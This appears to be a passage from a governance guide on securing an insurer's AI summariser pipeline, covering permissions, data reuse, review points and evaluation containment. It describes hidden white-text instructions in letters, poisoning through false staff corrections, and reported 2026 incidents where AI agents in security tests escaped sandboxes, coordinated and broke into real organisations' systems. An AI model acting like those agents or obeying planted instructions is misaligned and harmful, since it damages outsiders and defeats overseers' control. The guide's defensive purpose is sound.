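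A waiting period also delays security fixes, and publishing a fix shows attackers where the fault is. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the insurer installs 600 updates a year and one release in 50,000 is malicious. Installing every update immediately gives a 1.2% yearly chance of installing a malicious one. Suppose also that 20 of the updates fix serious faults, and that each day of delay on each fix carries a 0.01% chance that somebody exploits the fault. Waiting seven days for every update then adds a risk of about 1.4%, roughly the same size as the risk it removes.

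The insurer does much better if it delays the 580 ordinary updates and installs the 20 fixes immediately. The chance that one of those 20 is malicious is 0.04%. Attackers could label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so a platform engineer should confirm that the fault appears in a public security advisory and affects a part of the software that the insurer uses. If no fix is available yet, or the engineer doubts the fix, switching off the affected feature for a few days may be safer than waiting or installing immediately.

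These controls are based on incidents and engineering judgement more than on experiments. A waiting period works only because other people install new releases first, and it won't stop malware that stays inactive for two weeks.

### Permissions, tools and hidden instructions

Staff would soon want the summariser to answer questions about a customer's earlier letters. The simplest design gives the application one credential that opens the whole archive. A claims handler who works only on car claims could then ask about a neighbour's injury claim and get an answer, even though her own account can't open that file. The chatbot in CoSAI's example failed at the same point. The application should instead pass the handler's identity to the letter store, which returns only the letters she could open herself. The model never receives the others, so it can't reveal them.

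The scientists can't solve this by training the model to refuse. Permissions change whenever someone joins or leaves a team, and nobody would retrain the model each time. Training can also make the problem worse, because the model may memorise letters and repeat them to any user. ETSI requires the people in charge of the data to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, so the head of data faces the same decision about the 900 staff as about the outside evaluators.

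The application's tools need limits as well. The summariser only needs to read one letter and write to one draft field. If its credential allows nothing else, the model can't approve a payment, whatever it outputs. The payment system should also ignore the draft field and act only on a decision that a claims handler has entered. That would have prevented the "liability accepted" rule from triggering payments.

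A customer could also hide an instruction in a letter, for example in white text that the scanning software reads but staff don't see. The instruction might be to report that an inspector had confirmed the damage. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can't reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from text in the documents they retrieve. In their own experiments, models from seven families followed directions in an altered template, which they attribute to the models' ability to follow instructions rather than to a malfunction. This is only indirect evidence about letters, since a template has more authority than a customer's text. But it suggests why the weakness is hard to remove by training, since a summariser has to follow instructions to be useful.

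Training may still make such attacks fail more often. Suppose the scientists trained the model until it followed only one in 1,000 hidden instructions. A dishonest customer who sent one letter would probably fail, but a gang that sent 500 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The insurer could accept that risk if a successful attack produced one odd summary, but not if it triggered an automatic payment.

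| Problem | What the science team can do through training | What the application must do |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks about a file she may not open | Teach the model to refuse, without knowing who has permission today | Check her own permissions before fetching anything |
| The model repeats memorised letters | Train on cleaner data | Admit only users who may see that kind of data |
| The model tries to misuse a tool | Make it rarer | Withhold the permission |
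| A letter contains hidden instructions | Make the model obey them less often | Limit what a misled model can cause |
| The model states customers' claims as fact | Largely fix it with better summaries | Have a person confirm liability before payment |

The last problem is the only one the science team can come close to fully solving. RAND also lists input checks and regular monitoring as protections against prompt injection in live systems, though it does not measure how many attacks they stop. A check for white text takes little effort and is worth having, but an attacker who knows about it can hide the instruction another way.

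A summary distorted by text in the letter can still mislead the claims handler. The application can reduce this risk by showing the sentence in the letter that supports each statement. If the summary mentions an inspection, the handler then has a chance to notice that the only source is a line of white text.

### When logs and corrections become training data

The 900 staff correct summaries every day, and the scientists want to train the next model on those corrections. That would make the implementation team, which holds the corrections, a data provider. It would then need the same scrutiny as the labelling vendor, even though it works in the same building and nobody thinks of it as a supplier.

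The first issue is permission. ETSI requires operators to tell users how a system will use their data, including for retraining. The users here are the 900 staff, not the customers who wrote the letters. The requirement doesn't clearly cover those customers, so the insurer has to look to data protection law instead. The privacy officer must decide whether the insurer can lawfully reuse the letters, particularly those with health details.

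The clearest approach is to ask customers for permission on the claim form and store the answer with each letter, so that a program can leave out letters from anyone who declined or later changes their mind. If 30% of customers agreed, the insurer could use about 75,000 of the year's 250,000 letters, and it needs only a few thousand. However, people with serious injuries might refuse more often, which would leave too few of their letters in the training data. Before training, the scientists should compare the types of claim from customers who agreed and those who refused.

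Staff should also know about the reuse. If they suspect that managers are judging them by how many corrections they make, they may correct fewer summaries or make pointless edits to look busy. The insurer can replace staff names with random references before the scientists receive the data.

The letters also need cleaning again, which ETSI requires whenever developers and operators revise a model in response to user feedback.

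The data engineers also have to work out which summaries somebody checked. If 5% of the year's 250,000 summaries contain a mistake and staff correct 60% of those, 5,000 mistakes remain. A training program that treated every unedited summary as correct would train the new model on all of them. The application should therefore record whether the claims handler opened the letter and confirmed the summary. The 7,500 corrected summaries are more reliable, but training on them alone would limit the new model to letters that the previous model summarized incorrectly. The scientists need a mixture of corrected and confirmed examples.

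A dishonest employee could enter false corrections at the repair firm's request. The insurer can limit the damage by taking no more than ten examples from any one person for each training set. With 900 staff, that still allows up to 9,000 examples. An attacker who needed 50 poisoned examples, the low end of the usual range for GPT-3.5, would have to recruit five employees. A similar limit on letters that mention the same repair firm would help protect against false text from outside.

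The implementation team should send each batch with its own handover form. The form would list the model version that produced each summary, the customer's answer about reuse, and the instructions the application was using at the time. ETSI recommends logging changes to those instructions. For example, if an engineer changed them in March to leave out minor injuries, the data engineers need to know before they mix February's summaries with April's.

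## Test environments and outside evaluators

The insurer's map has seven handoffs, none of which leads to the outside evaluators. Reviewers can easily leave testing off a map because nothing the evaluators build goes into the product. But evaluators receive a model before anyone knows how it behaves, and they often run it in a **sandbox**, an isolated computing environment that another team or company may have built. The reviewers should add an eighth handoff and ask the same five questions about it.

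Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to test what it can do without them, which makes such tests riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment on how readily a model attacked the computers around it during a security test. The model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product.

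The insurer's summariser is unlikely to break into another company, but testing it could still do damage. Suppose the evaluators hide payment instructions in 200 letters to see whether the summariser follows them. They use a copy of the claims software that the implementation team forgot to disconnect from the bank. If ten of the instructions each trigger a £1,500 payment, the test costs the insurer £15,000.

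### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. OpenAI ran the test itself, in a sandbox it had set up and checked. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

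No contractor was at fault, but different people inside OpenAI knew different parts of what was happening. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and they rebuilt it. The leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face four days later.

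OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. The dates support Axios' harsher conclusion, since somebody at OpenAI saw the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the breach.

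OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how effective they are.

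Faulty exercises were part of the problem. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Some were impossible, which Wijk and colleagues describe as a mistake by ExploitGym's developers. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed is more likely to look for an illegitimate one, so a faulty exercise can put outsiders at risk as well as distort the score.

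### Several laboratories, one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The runs involved test environments built by Irregular, a company that AI laboratories hire to assess the security risks of new models. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

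Anthropic doesn't say which company was supposed to check the connection. It lists precautions on both sides that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the test. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, although the earliest of the three cases dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

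According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for something this rare, since a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. Another case, from January, was discovered only in August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how large a search was needed to find all four cases.

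On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta said it was investigating. It did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular told reporters the cause was the fault Anthropic had disclosed the week before. If so, Anthropic's review had already found the problem. OpenAI reported a separate case in an Irregular environment on 4 August, and Google confirmed a case in September.

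*Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor Irregular's account. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for a scenario about a dishonest employee who wants data from a protected database. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but they missed a little-known website with the same name, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". The models' instructions gave the internal addresses of the fictional target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a few, they targeted the real website, which was poorly protected.

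Irregular also insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic agrees that its models left through an open connection and did not have to break out. However, Irregular's claim that the issue came from a single scenario is hard to reconcile with the three that Anthropic describes. The shared name explains only one of them, and Irregular says little about the other two.

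Irregular disabled the affected test and expanded its manual reviews. It also wants to recheck invented names before every run, because someone could register a matching website at any time. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules for evaluators.

Anthropic's view of the cause changed during August. At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By the end of the month it blamed both, including the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. This affects who can fix the problem, because a contractor can close a network connection but only the developer can retrain the model.

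### Who is accountable for containment

When a contractor runs the test, accountability for containing the model could stay with its owner or pass to the contractor.

The owner decides to switch off the safeguards, chooses the contractor and benefits from the results. It usually knows most about what the model can do, and it can often stop the test because the model runs on its servers. If hiring a contractor removed the owner's accountability, the owner would have less reason to avoid a cheap and careless one. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, took the view that the owner remains accountable in Meta's case, and sent her questions about isolation, detection and the approval of reduced safeguards to Meta's chief executive. Anthropic voluntarily accepted similar responsibility, writing that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

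On the other hand, the contractor builds the sandbox and can inspect all of it. Irregular's engineers chose the invented name, so they were in the best position to check whether a real company used it. A careful contractor protects all its clients at once. If each client has to inspect the same sandbox, they duplicate the work, or each assumes that another has done it. A contractor that loses nothing when containment fails has little reason to refuse a rushed job, and Irregular typically has to finish its tests in 48 to 72 hours. Close supervision by the owner can also make the evaluator less independent.

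These are good reasons to make the contractor responsible for building and checking the sandbox, and to make it pay the owner if it is careless, but not to release the owner from accountability. A company whose systems a model has broken into didn't choose the contractor and may never have heard of it. That company needs one organisation to deal with, and this should be the owner, because the owner decided to run the model without its safeguards.

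This answer depends on the owner being able to refuse or stop the test. If someone downloads an open-weight model and tests it at home, the developer can do neither, so the tester has to be accountable. A government tester may fall in between. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Here the internet access was deliberate. If the institute chose to allow it, the institute should be accountable for containment, while Anthropic still has to correct the model's behaviour.

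The insurer owns both the fine-tuned model and the copy of the claims software, so it is accountable for any test, no matter who runs it. Its head of security should probably approve tests, since he can already switch off the summariser without asking anyone.

### What to agree before a test

The table adapts Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators and OpenAI's changes for use at an ordinary company. Both companies adopted these measures in response to their own failures, and neither has published a trial of how well they work.

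| Question | What the agreement should specify | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the test touch? | Permitted systems, data and actions, and what is off limits | The copy of the claims software and 200 cleaned letters, with no live records or real payments |
| Who proves that it is isolated? | A named person on each side, who checks before every run and records the result | An engineer tries to reach the bank from the copy, then an evaluator tries |
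| Can the model complete the tasks? | Evidence that each task has a permitted solution | The evaluators complete each task by hand once |
| Who watches? | A monitoring program that knows the permitted targets, and a person who receives its alerts | An alert to the security team if the copy contacts any other system |
| Who can stop it? | Either side, without the other's consent; one named person approves a restart | The lead evaluator or the head of security can stop it, and only the head of security can restart it |
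| Who tells affected outsiders? | One named person, with a deadline | The head of security, within 24 hours of a suspected breach |

The model's instructions also have to state the permitted targets. Anthropic tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The second is a claim about the sandbox, and if it is wrong, the model may treat any real company it finds as part of the exercise.

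Isolation needs checking before every run because the environment changes between runs. If an engineer reconnects the claims software to the bank on Tuesday to fix a fault, Monday's check no longer applies. For security tests of powerful models, Anthropic also asks evaluators to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access, a precaution that would be excessive for a summariser.

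OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Because checks can miss flaws, the agreement also needs to provide for someone to monitor the test. This is difficult in a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack things, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate actions. The monitor can identify the dangerous ones only if it has been given the permitted targets. The insurer's test has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An attempted payment inside the copy is a normal result, while any message from the copy to the bank means that the isolation has failed.

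### How much freedom evaluators need

An owner that lets evaluators do almost nothing makes testing very safe but learns little about its model. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what the model could help them do. Irregular sells such tests, so it has an interest in saying this, but Anthropic also accepts that some tests need internet access. For these tests, Anthropic and the evaluator work together to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the permitted targets.

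Safety checks also take time away from testing. If an evaluator has 48 to 72 hours and spends 24 of them checking the sandbox, it loses a third to a half of its time. The owner should extend the deadline so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between a rushed check and a shallow test.

METR's investigation shows how much access can matter. OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their second draft, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On the last visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stayed only the planned two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

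The access still had limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and the researchers did not examine how it had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is not fully independent. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to have deep access after serious incidents and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

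The owner can strictly limit what a test can reach and still leave the evaluators free within those limits. The insurer's evaluators should be able to write any letter they like, try any instruction and choose their own 200 letters from the cleaned archive. If the implementation engineers chose the letters, they might pick neatly typed ones, and the evaluators would never see how the summariser handles bad handwriting. The evaluators should send their findings directly to the head of claims, who decides on the release. The insurer can ask them to remove customers' details before sharing the report more widely, but it shouldn't be able to remove a bad result.

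## Where to place reviews, and what each one decides

A review is most useful just before a step that is hard to undo. For example, the insurer can't take letters back once it has sent them to a vendor, and after training, nobody can read the weights to find out what went into them. The table lists five such points. If the earlier division of responsibility already assigns a decision to someone, that person signs the review.

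| Review point | Question | Evidence | Who signs | Who may refuse | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept a provider or dataset | Can this firm have our letters, and can we train on what it returns? | The firm's answers about its systems and subcontractors; a sample of summaries compared with the claim files | Head of data | Head of security for the provider, a claims handler for the dataset | A breach, a new subcontractor, a changed labelling guide or a false summary |
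| 2. Approve a training run | Is this the recipe we want to build from? | The code, the settings, and the fingerprints of the dataset and starting model | Head of science | A scientist who didn't write the recipe | Any edit to the recipe, or a problem with an item in it |
| 3. Accept a model from the science team | Can we build on this model safely? | A valid signature, the handover form, and tests that the implementation team has repeated | Head of implementation | Head of platform | A compressed copy, a new chat template or a newly discovered weakness |
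| 4. Release to users | Should 900 staff rely on this, and for what? | The evaluators' findings, a trial of the whole application and a tested way back to the old version | Head of claims | Heads of science, implementation and security | New users, a new use or an incident |
| 5. Approve a later change | Does this alter what the system does or what people can assume about it? | The change itself and the results of automatic tests | A colleague of the author, or the head of claims for a new use | Whoever reviews it | An incident, or a rise in staff corrections |

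The second review applies only to the run that builds a model for release, so scientists can still experiment without asking.

Anyone who refuses approval should say what evidence would change their decision. The scientists can't act on "I'm not convinced", but they may be able to answer "show me the scores for handwritten letters" in an afternoon.

### What the standards ask for

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Booth and colleagues only make recommendations, and they give most of them a high, medium or low priority.

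| Review point | ETSI requires | ETSI recommends | Booth and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider or dataset | Due diligence on providers; a risk assessment of outside components | Checking that the provider follows the standard; noting the address and date of public data | Analysing data for poisoning, bias and tampering (high); listing data of unknown origin (medium) |
| 2. Training run | A separate environment with technical controls on access | Nothing specific | Monitoring training continuously (high); documenting the whole process (low) |
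| 3. Model | Re-running evaluations on released models; supplying hashes | Sharing the developers' test findings with operators | Scanning for malware and backdoors, and testing thoroughly (high) |
| 4. Release | Security tests by developers, then tests by operators before deployment | Independent security testers | A design review by a qualified person who didn't work on the design, plus automated checks (high) |
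| 5. Later change | A new look at the risks when a setting changes; telling users before a model update | Treating a major update as a new model | Retesting after retraining or new data; rules for when to stop or go back to an old version (high) |

Neither document requires a signature at each point. Booth and colleagues come closest when they suggest considering human approval for security checks above a risk threshold. An insurer could meet every "shall" in ETSI's document and still have its implementation engineers test their own work, because independent testers are only a "should".

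Some approvals also need to expire even if nothing obvious has changed. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" in the British code as ranging from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones. In January 2026, ETSI published a separate framework for continuously assessing AI systems that change over time, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026).

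### Automatic checks and judgement

If two competent people with the same evidence would always give the same answer, a program should do the check. For example, a program can confirm that a fingerprint matches, that the dataset is on the accepted list, and that the code contains no passwords. But a person has to decide whether a test measures the right thing.

Test scores need both a program and a person to check them. A program can compare a score with a threshold, but a few good results prove less for a language model than for ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs. Grzelak, Olive and Pande make this point in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, their account of how Google checks its own AI security. Suppose the summariser wrongly accepts liability in one run out of 20 on a particular letter. Three test runs would miss the mistake 86% of the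 time, and the implementation team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A program can easily do 59 runs, but a person has to think of including that letter in the tests.

Grzelak and colleagues observe that companies have well-established ways to review code, but that datasets with billions of entries are much harder to assess. The insurer has only 20,000 summaries, so a program can list every record that differs from the last accepted version. If the list has 30 entries, a claims handler can read them all.

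Programs can also approve routine changes if the rules are strict. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads proposed changes to Meta's software. It can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a listed safe category, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk prevents automatic acceptance. The model also can't accept an engineer's change that somebody has already rejected, which stops engineers from using it to get around a colleague.

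### Reviewing 300 changes a month

The first four reviews might happen a few times a year, but the fifth happens every day. Suppose the insurer makes 300 changes a month to the summariser, its training code and its settings, including about 50 updates to outside software. If each review took two days, the insurer would need 600 reviewer-days a month. The 12 scientists and eight implementation engineers have 400 working days a month between them, so they would fall behind even if they did nothing else.

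Sorting the changes by risk cuts the work to about 49 days, or an eighth of the two teams' time.

| Group | Changes a month | Time for each | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review (5%): payments, permissions, training data and the connection to the claims software | 15 | 2 days | 30 |
| Short review (25%): instructions to the model, shared training code and anything else that could alter summaries | 75 | A quarter of a day | 18.75 |
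| Automatic checks only (70%): approved software updates, screen text and new tests | 210 | None | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 48.75 |

A program should sort changes by what they affect, because an author in a hurry tends to call her own change minor. Size is a poor guide, since the rule that sent "liability accepted" letters to the payment queue might have been one line long. Authors should be able to ask for a stricter review but not a lighter one.

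Meta sorts changes on a far larger scale. According to Adams and colleagues, its system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let through more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The system selects changes that already look safe, so the lower rate doesn't show that automatic review works better than human review. Its safeguards are a better reason to copy it. Each of Meta's standard tasks for AI-written changes qualifies only after 60 days without causing an incident, each has a daily limit, and Meta can block any of them permanently.

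The workload will probably grow. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within a day was falling. The same growth at the insurer would mean 453 changes and about 74 reviewer-days a month, even with sorting.

### Keeping reviews from blocking work

Research on ordinary software gives little support for heavy approval processes. DORA, a research programme on how teams deliver software, found no evidence linking formal approval by people outside the team to fewer failed changes (*Streamlining change approval*). Such approval was linked to slower delivery, and teams that release less often tend to release larger, riskier batches. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, backed by automatic tests, and that high-risk changes get extra scrutiny.

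*Implementing technology change*, a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers firms more like the insurer. It examines more than a million changes made in 2019 by a sample of 23 firms, seven of them insurers. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. So did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, which is a reason to keep some formal governance. Both findings are correlations, and firms with modern software may find it easier to release both often and safely. Neither study examines dishonest insiders, who are part of the reason for requiring a colleague's approval.

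The FCA also linked old technology to more failed changes, and every insurer that responded relied on some old technology. The connection between the summariser and the claims software therefore belongs in the full-review group.

Reviewers need deadlines as well. The insurer could allow one working day for a short review and three for a full one. If the reviewer is late, the request should go to a deputy. It should never be approved automatically, because a busy reviewer could then approve a change by ignoring it.

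When a review holds back a risky change, asking for evidence that the change is safe would be more useful than setting a date, because delay alone doesn't make it safer. Meta used to hold back high-risk changes during "code freezes", periods when it restricted changes to avoid outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) explains that a developer could rework the change to lower its risk score or wait until Monday, when the freeze ended.

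If the normal route is slow, people will call their changes emergencies. DORA advises making the normal route fast enough to handle real emergencies. Emergency changes usually made up 3–5% of the total in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. At the insurer, 20% would be 60 emergencies a month, which would suggest either very fragile software or staff who have learned to bypass the normal route.

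### What could slip through

Even careful companies miss some faults. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that tests every change extensively, has a colleague review it and releases it gradually. A few changes still cause severe incidents, for example because two systems interact unexpectedly. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), about 5% of changes to Prime Video's live software led to recorded incidents, while the FCA's figure was 1.6%.

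Suppose 15 of the insurer's changes are bad each month and the sorting program sends 12 of them to human reviewers. The other three get only automatic checks. That 80% catch rate may be optimistic. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, and the insurer has far less data to build one.

A reviewer should therefore read a random tenth of the automatic group each month. That is 21 changes, which take about five days to review at a quarter of a day each. The sample would have a 27% chance of including at least one bad change in a given month and a 98% chance over a year.

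The sample would miss about 32 of the year's 36 bad changes, so it is mainly useful for testing the sorting rules. If two of the 21 should have had a full review, the rules need to change. Even if the samples contained no bad changes all year, there could still have been about 28 in the group.

Some changes never reach the sorting program. Most firms in the FCA's review didn't effectively track changes by their suppliers. For instance, if the labelling vendor replaces a third of its annotators, nothing appears in the insurer's system, so the contract has to require notice. A dishonest engineer could split a harmful change into five harmless-looking pieces. The reviewer can look for this by picking one author each month and reading all of that person's changes together.

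### Why another signature may add little

Managers often respond to a failure by adding another approver, but DORA lists extra process among the common mistakes. A new approver helps only if they catch faults the others miss.

Suppose three checks miss 10%, 20% and 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six in 1,000. If the second and third checks also miss every fault that the first one misses, 100 in 1,000 get past all three, the same as with the first check alone.

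Real checks are usually somewhere in between. If 5% of faults are invisible to all three checks, and the checks miss the rest independently, about 5.2% of faults get through, almost nine times the 0.6% that the insurer would expect from multiplying the miss rates.

"Liability accepted" was one of these invisible faults. Another engineer with the same score report would have approved the model too. But a claims handler with the claim files would cut the 5.2% to about 1.6%, even if she missed 30% of faults of every kind.

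AI reviewers can have the same problem. Grzelak and colleagues suggest using a second model to judge the first one's answers, but warn that a malicious input can pass through the first model and mislead the judge. At the insurer, white text in a customer's letter might do this. It couldn't affect a fixed rule that lets the summariser write only to the draft field, because that rule doesn't depend on the letter.

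Extra signatures can do harm if each signer assumes the others have looked closely. The insurer should give each signer different evidence and ask them to record what they examined.

### Google's assurance functions

An approval is based on what people knew at the time. Google has separate teams that keep checking whether its controls work. Grzelak and colleagues call this security assurance and compare it to having a second person review someone's work. The table adapts their four functions to the insurer, whose security team has only five people.

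| Function | What it does at Google | A small version at the insurer | What it could reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability management | Scans storage, code and AI training systems for known weaknesses | The platform team runs a scanner every night | Acceptance of a model |
| Detection and response | Looks for attacks that have got past the controls, then contains them | The security team gets alerts from the letter and model stores | Acceptance of a dataset that someone has edited |
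| Threat intelligence | Studies who is attacking and how | The security team subscribes to a service | Approval of a provider |
| Red teaming | Attacks Google's own systems | The outside evaluators attack a copy once a year | A release |

All four pass their findings to the people who fix the problems, and they also help each other. If the red team finds a new weakness, vulnerability management builds an automatic test for it. At the insurer, an evaluator might discover that white text fools the summariser, and the platform team could then check every incoming letter for it. The check no longer needs an expert, so the evaluators can look for something new.

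Grzelak and colleagues recommend including data tools a company has built itself, because these often lack strong security. The insurer's labelling system would be an obvious candidate. They also recommend testing the whole product, since parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as the summariser and the payment queue were. But Google is describing its own work and gives no figures on how many faults each function finds, so only outside audits could show how well the functions perform.

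### Exceptions

Sometimes a team can't meet a requirement in time. ETSI lets operators use a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component if they justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections. They must also share the justification with users, here the 900 staff. Booth and colleagues also expect an organisation to justify any security requirement that it relaxes or waives. Neither document specifies who may grant an exception or how long it may last.

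At the insurer, the person who signs at that review point should grant the exception, with the head of security's agreement. If that person is also requesting it, an executive should decide instead. Thirty days is enough for most repairs, and one renewal is reasonable. After that, the insurer should either fix the problem or change the rule. The record should include the rule, the reason for the exception, the extra risk, any temporary protection, who approved it and when it expires. The training and release programs should check the expiry date, so that work stops on day 31 unless somebody has renewed the exception.

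The form should give the extra risk as a number where possible. Suppose the second identifier detector breaks the day before 2,000 letters are due at the vendor, and the data engineers ask to send them after a single pass. On the earlier figures, about 117 letters would still contain an identifier, compared with about 12 after two passes. The head of data must decide whether to expose about 105 more customers to save a few days, and he should probably refuse. He might agree if the form said only "detector outage, low risk".

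Exceptions also pile up unless they expire. If the insurer grants five a month and each lasts 30 days, about five are open at any time. Without expiry dates, 60 would be open after a year, and the written rules would no longer describe the pipeline. Several requests about the same rule suggest that the rule is wrong.

Emergencies need a standing exception. An engineer can put in an urgent fix with one colleague's approval, and the full review follows within two working days. Switching off a feature needs no approval.

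### Signs that a review has stopped working

**Approvals after the fact.** Except in declared emergencies, reviewers should approve a change before it is made. A program can check this by comparing the approval time with the change time for all 300 changes. It can also list approvals that took less than a minute, which is too little time to read a training recipe.

A review provides little assurance if the reviewer can't refuse. Many firms in the FCA's review had a board that approved major changes. These boards approved over 90% of the changes they saw, and some rejected none all year, yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is failing, because a perfect board would still approve 96% of proposals if 4% were bad, and authors may fix problems before the meeting. Asking each reviewer about the last change they stopped or altered, and what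 happened to them afterwards, is more informative. If the head of security lost his place in the planning meetings after delaying a release, his next approval is weak evidence that a release is safe.

A reviewer who sees only a score report can't notice what it leaves out. Before the head of claims signs a release, she should spend half an hour testing a copy of the whole application with ten letters of her own. If one of the letters tests for the "liability accepted" mistake, she can see whether the claim reaches the payment queue.

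## Checking that the arrangement works

The insurer can measure protection by the share of identifiers that its detector removes from letters, or by the minutes it takes to cut off a vendor's access. The numbers of approvals signed, annotators trained in confidentiality and letters run through the detector measure activity, which can stay high while protection falls. For example, if an engineer speeds up the detector by skipping handwritten pages, the insurer still processes all 400,000 letters, but more names reach the vendor.

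A year without incidents is weak evidence that the arrangement works. The insurer estimated a 4% chance per year of a leak at the vendor, which implies a 96% chance of a year without one. If the true risk were 12%, that chance would still be 88%. The insurer therefore needs tests that can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident.

### Four tests

The pass marks below are invented for a firm of this size. The security team should choose the record, the model and the day, because the people who built a control tend to test the cases they had in mind.

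| Test | What to do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a record forwards | Pick one letter and find every model that learned from it | A complete list within an hour, with a named person who can withdraw each live model |
| Trace a model backwards | Pick the live model and list its data, code, settings and approvers | Every fingerprint matches a stored file, and every approval came before the step it allowed |
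| Cut off a vendor | Phone the platform team without warning and ask it to close all the vendor's access | Every account, key and shared link fails within 15 minutes, even for annotators who are already logged in |
| Plant marked records | Add harmless fakes to the letters and summaries | Checks before training catch at least 97 of 100 fake identifiers and all 20 false summaries |

### Tracing one letter

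Suppose the security team picks the letter about the kitchen fire. A data engineer starts with its random reference and works forwards.

1. The provenance record shows that the letter went to the vendor in the third batch, came back with a summary and entered the training set of 20,000. A scientist also put it in a separate set of 500 fire claims.
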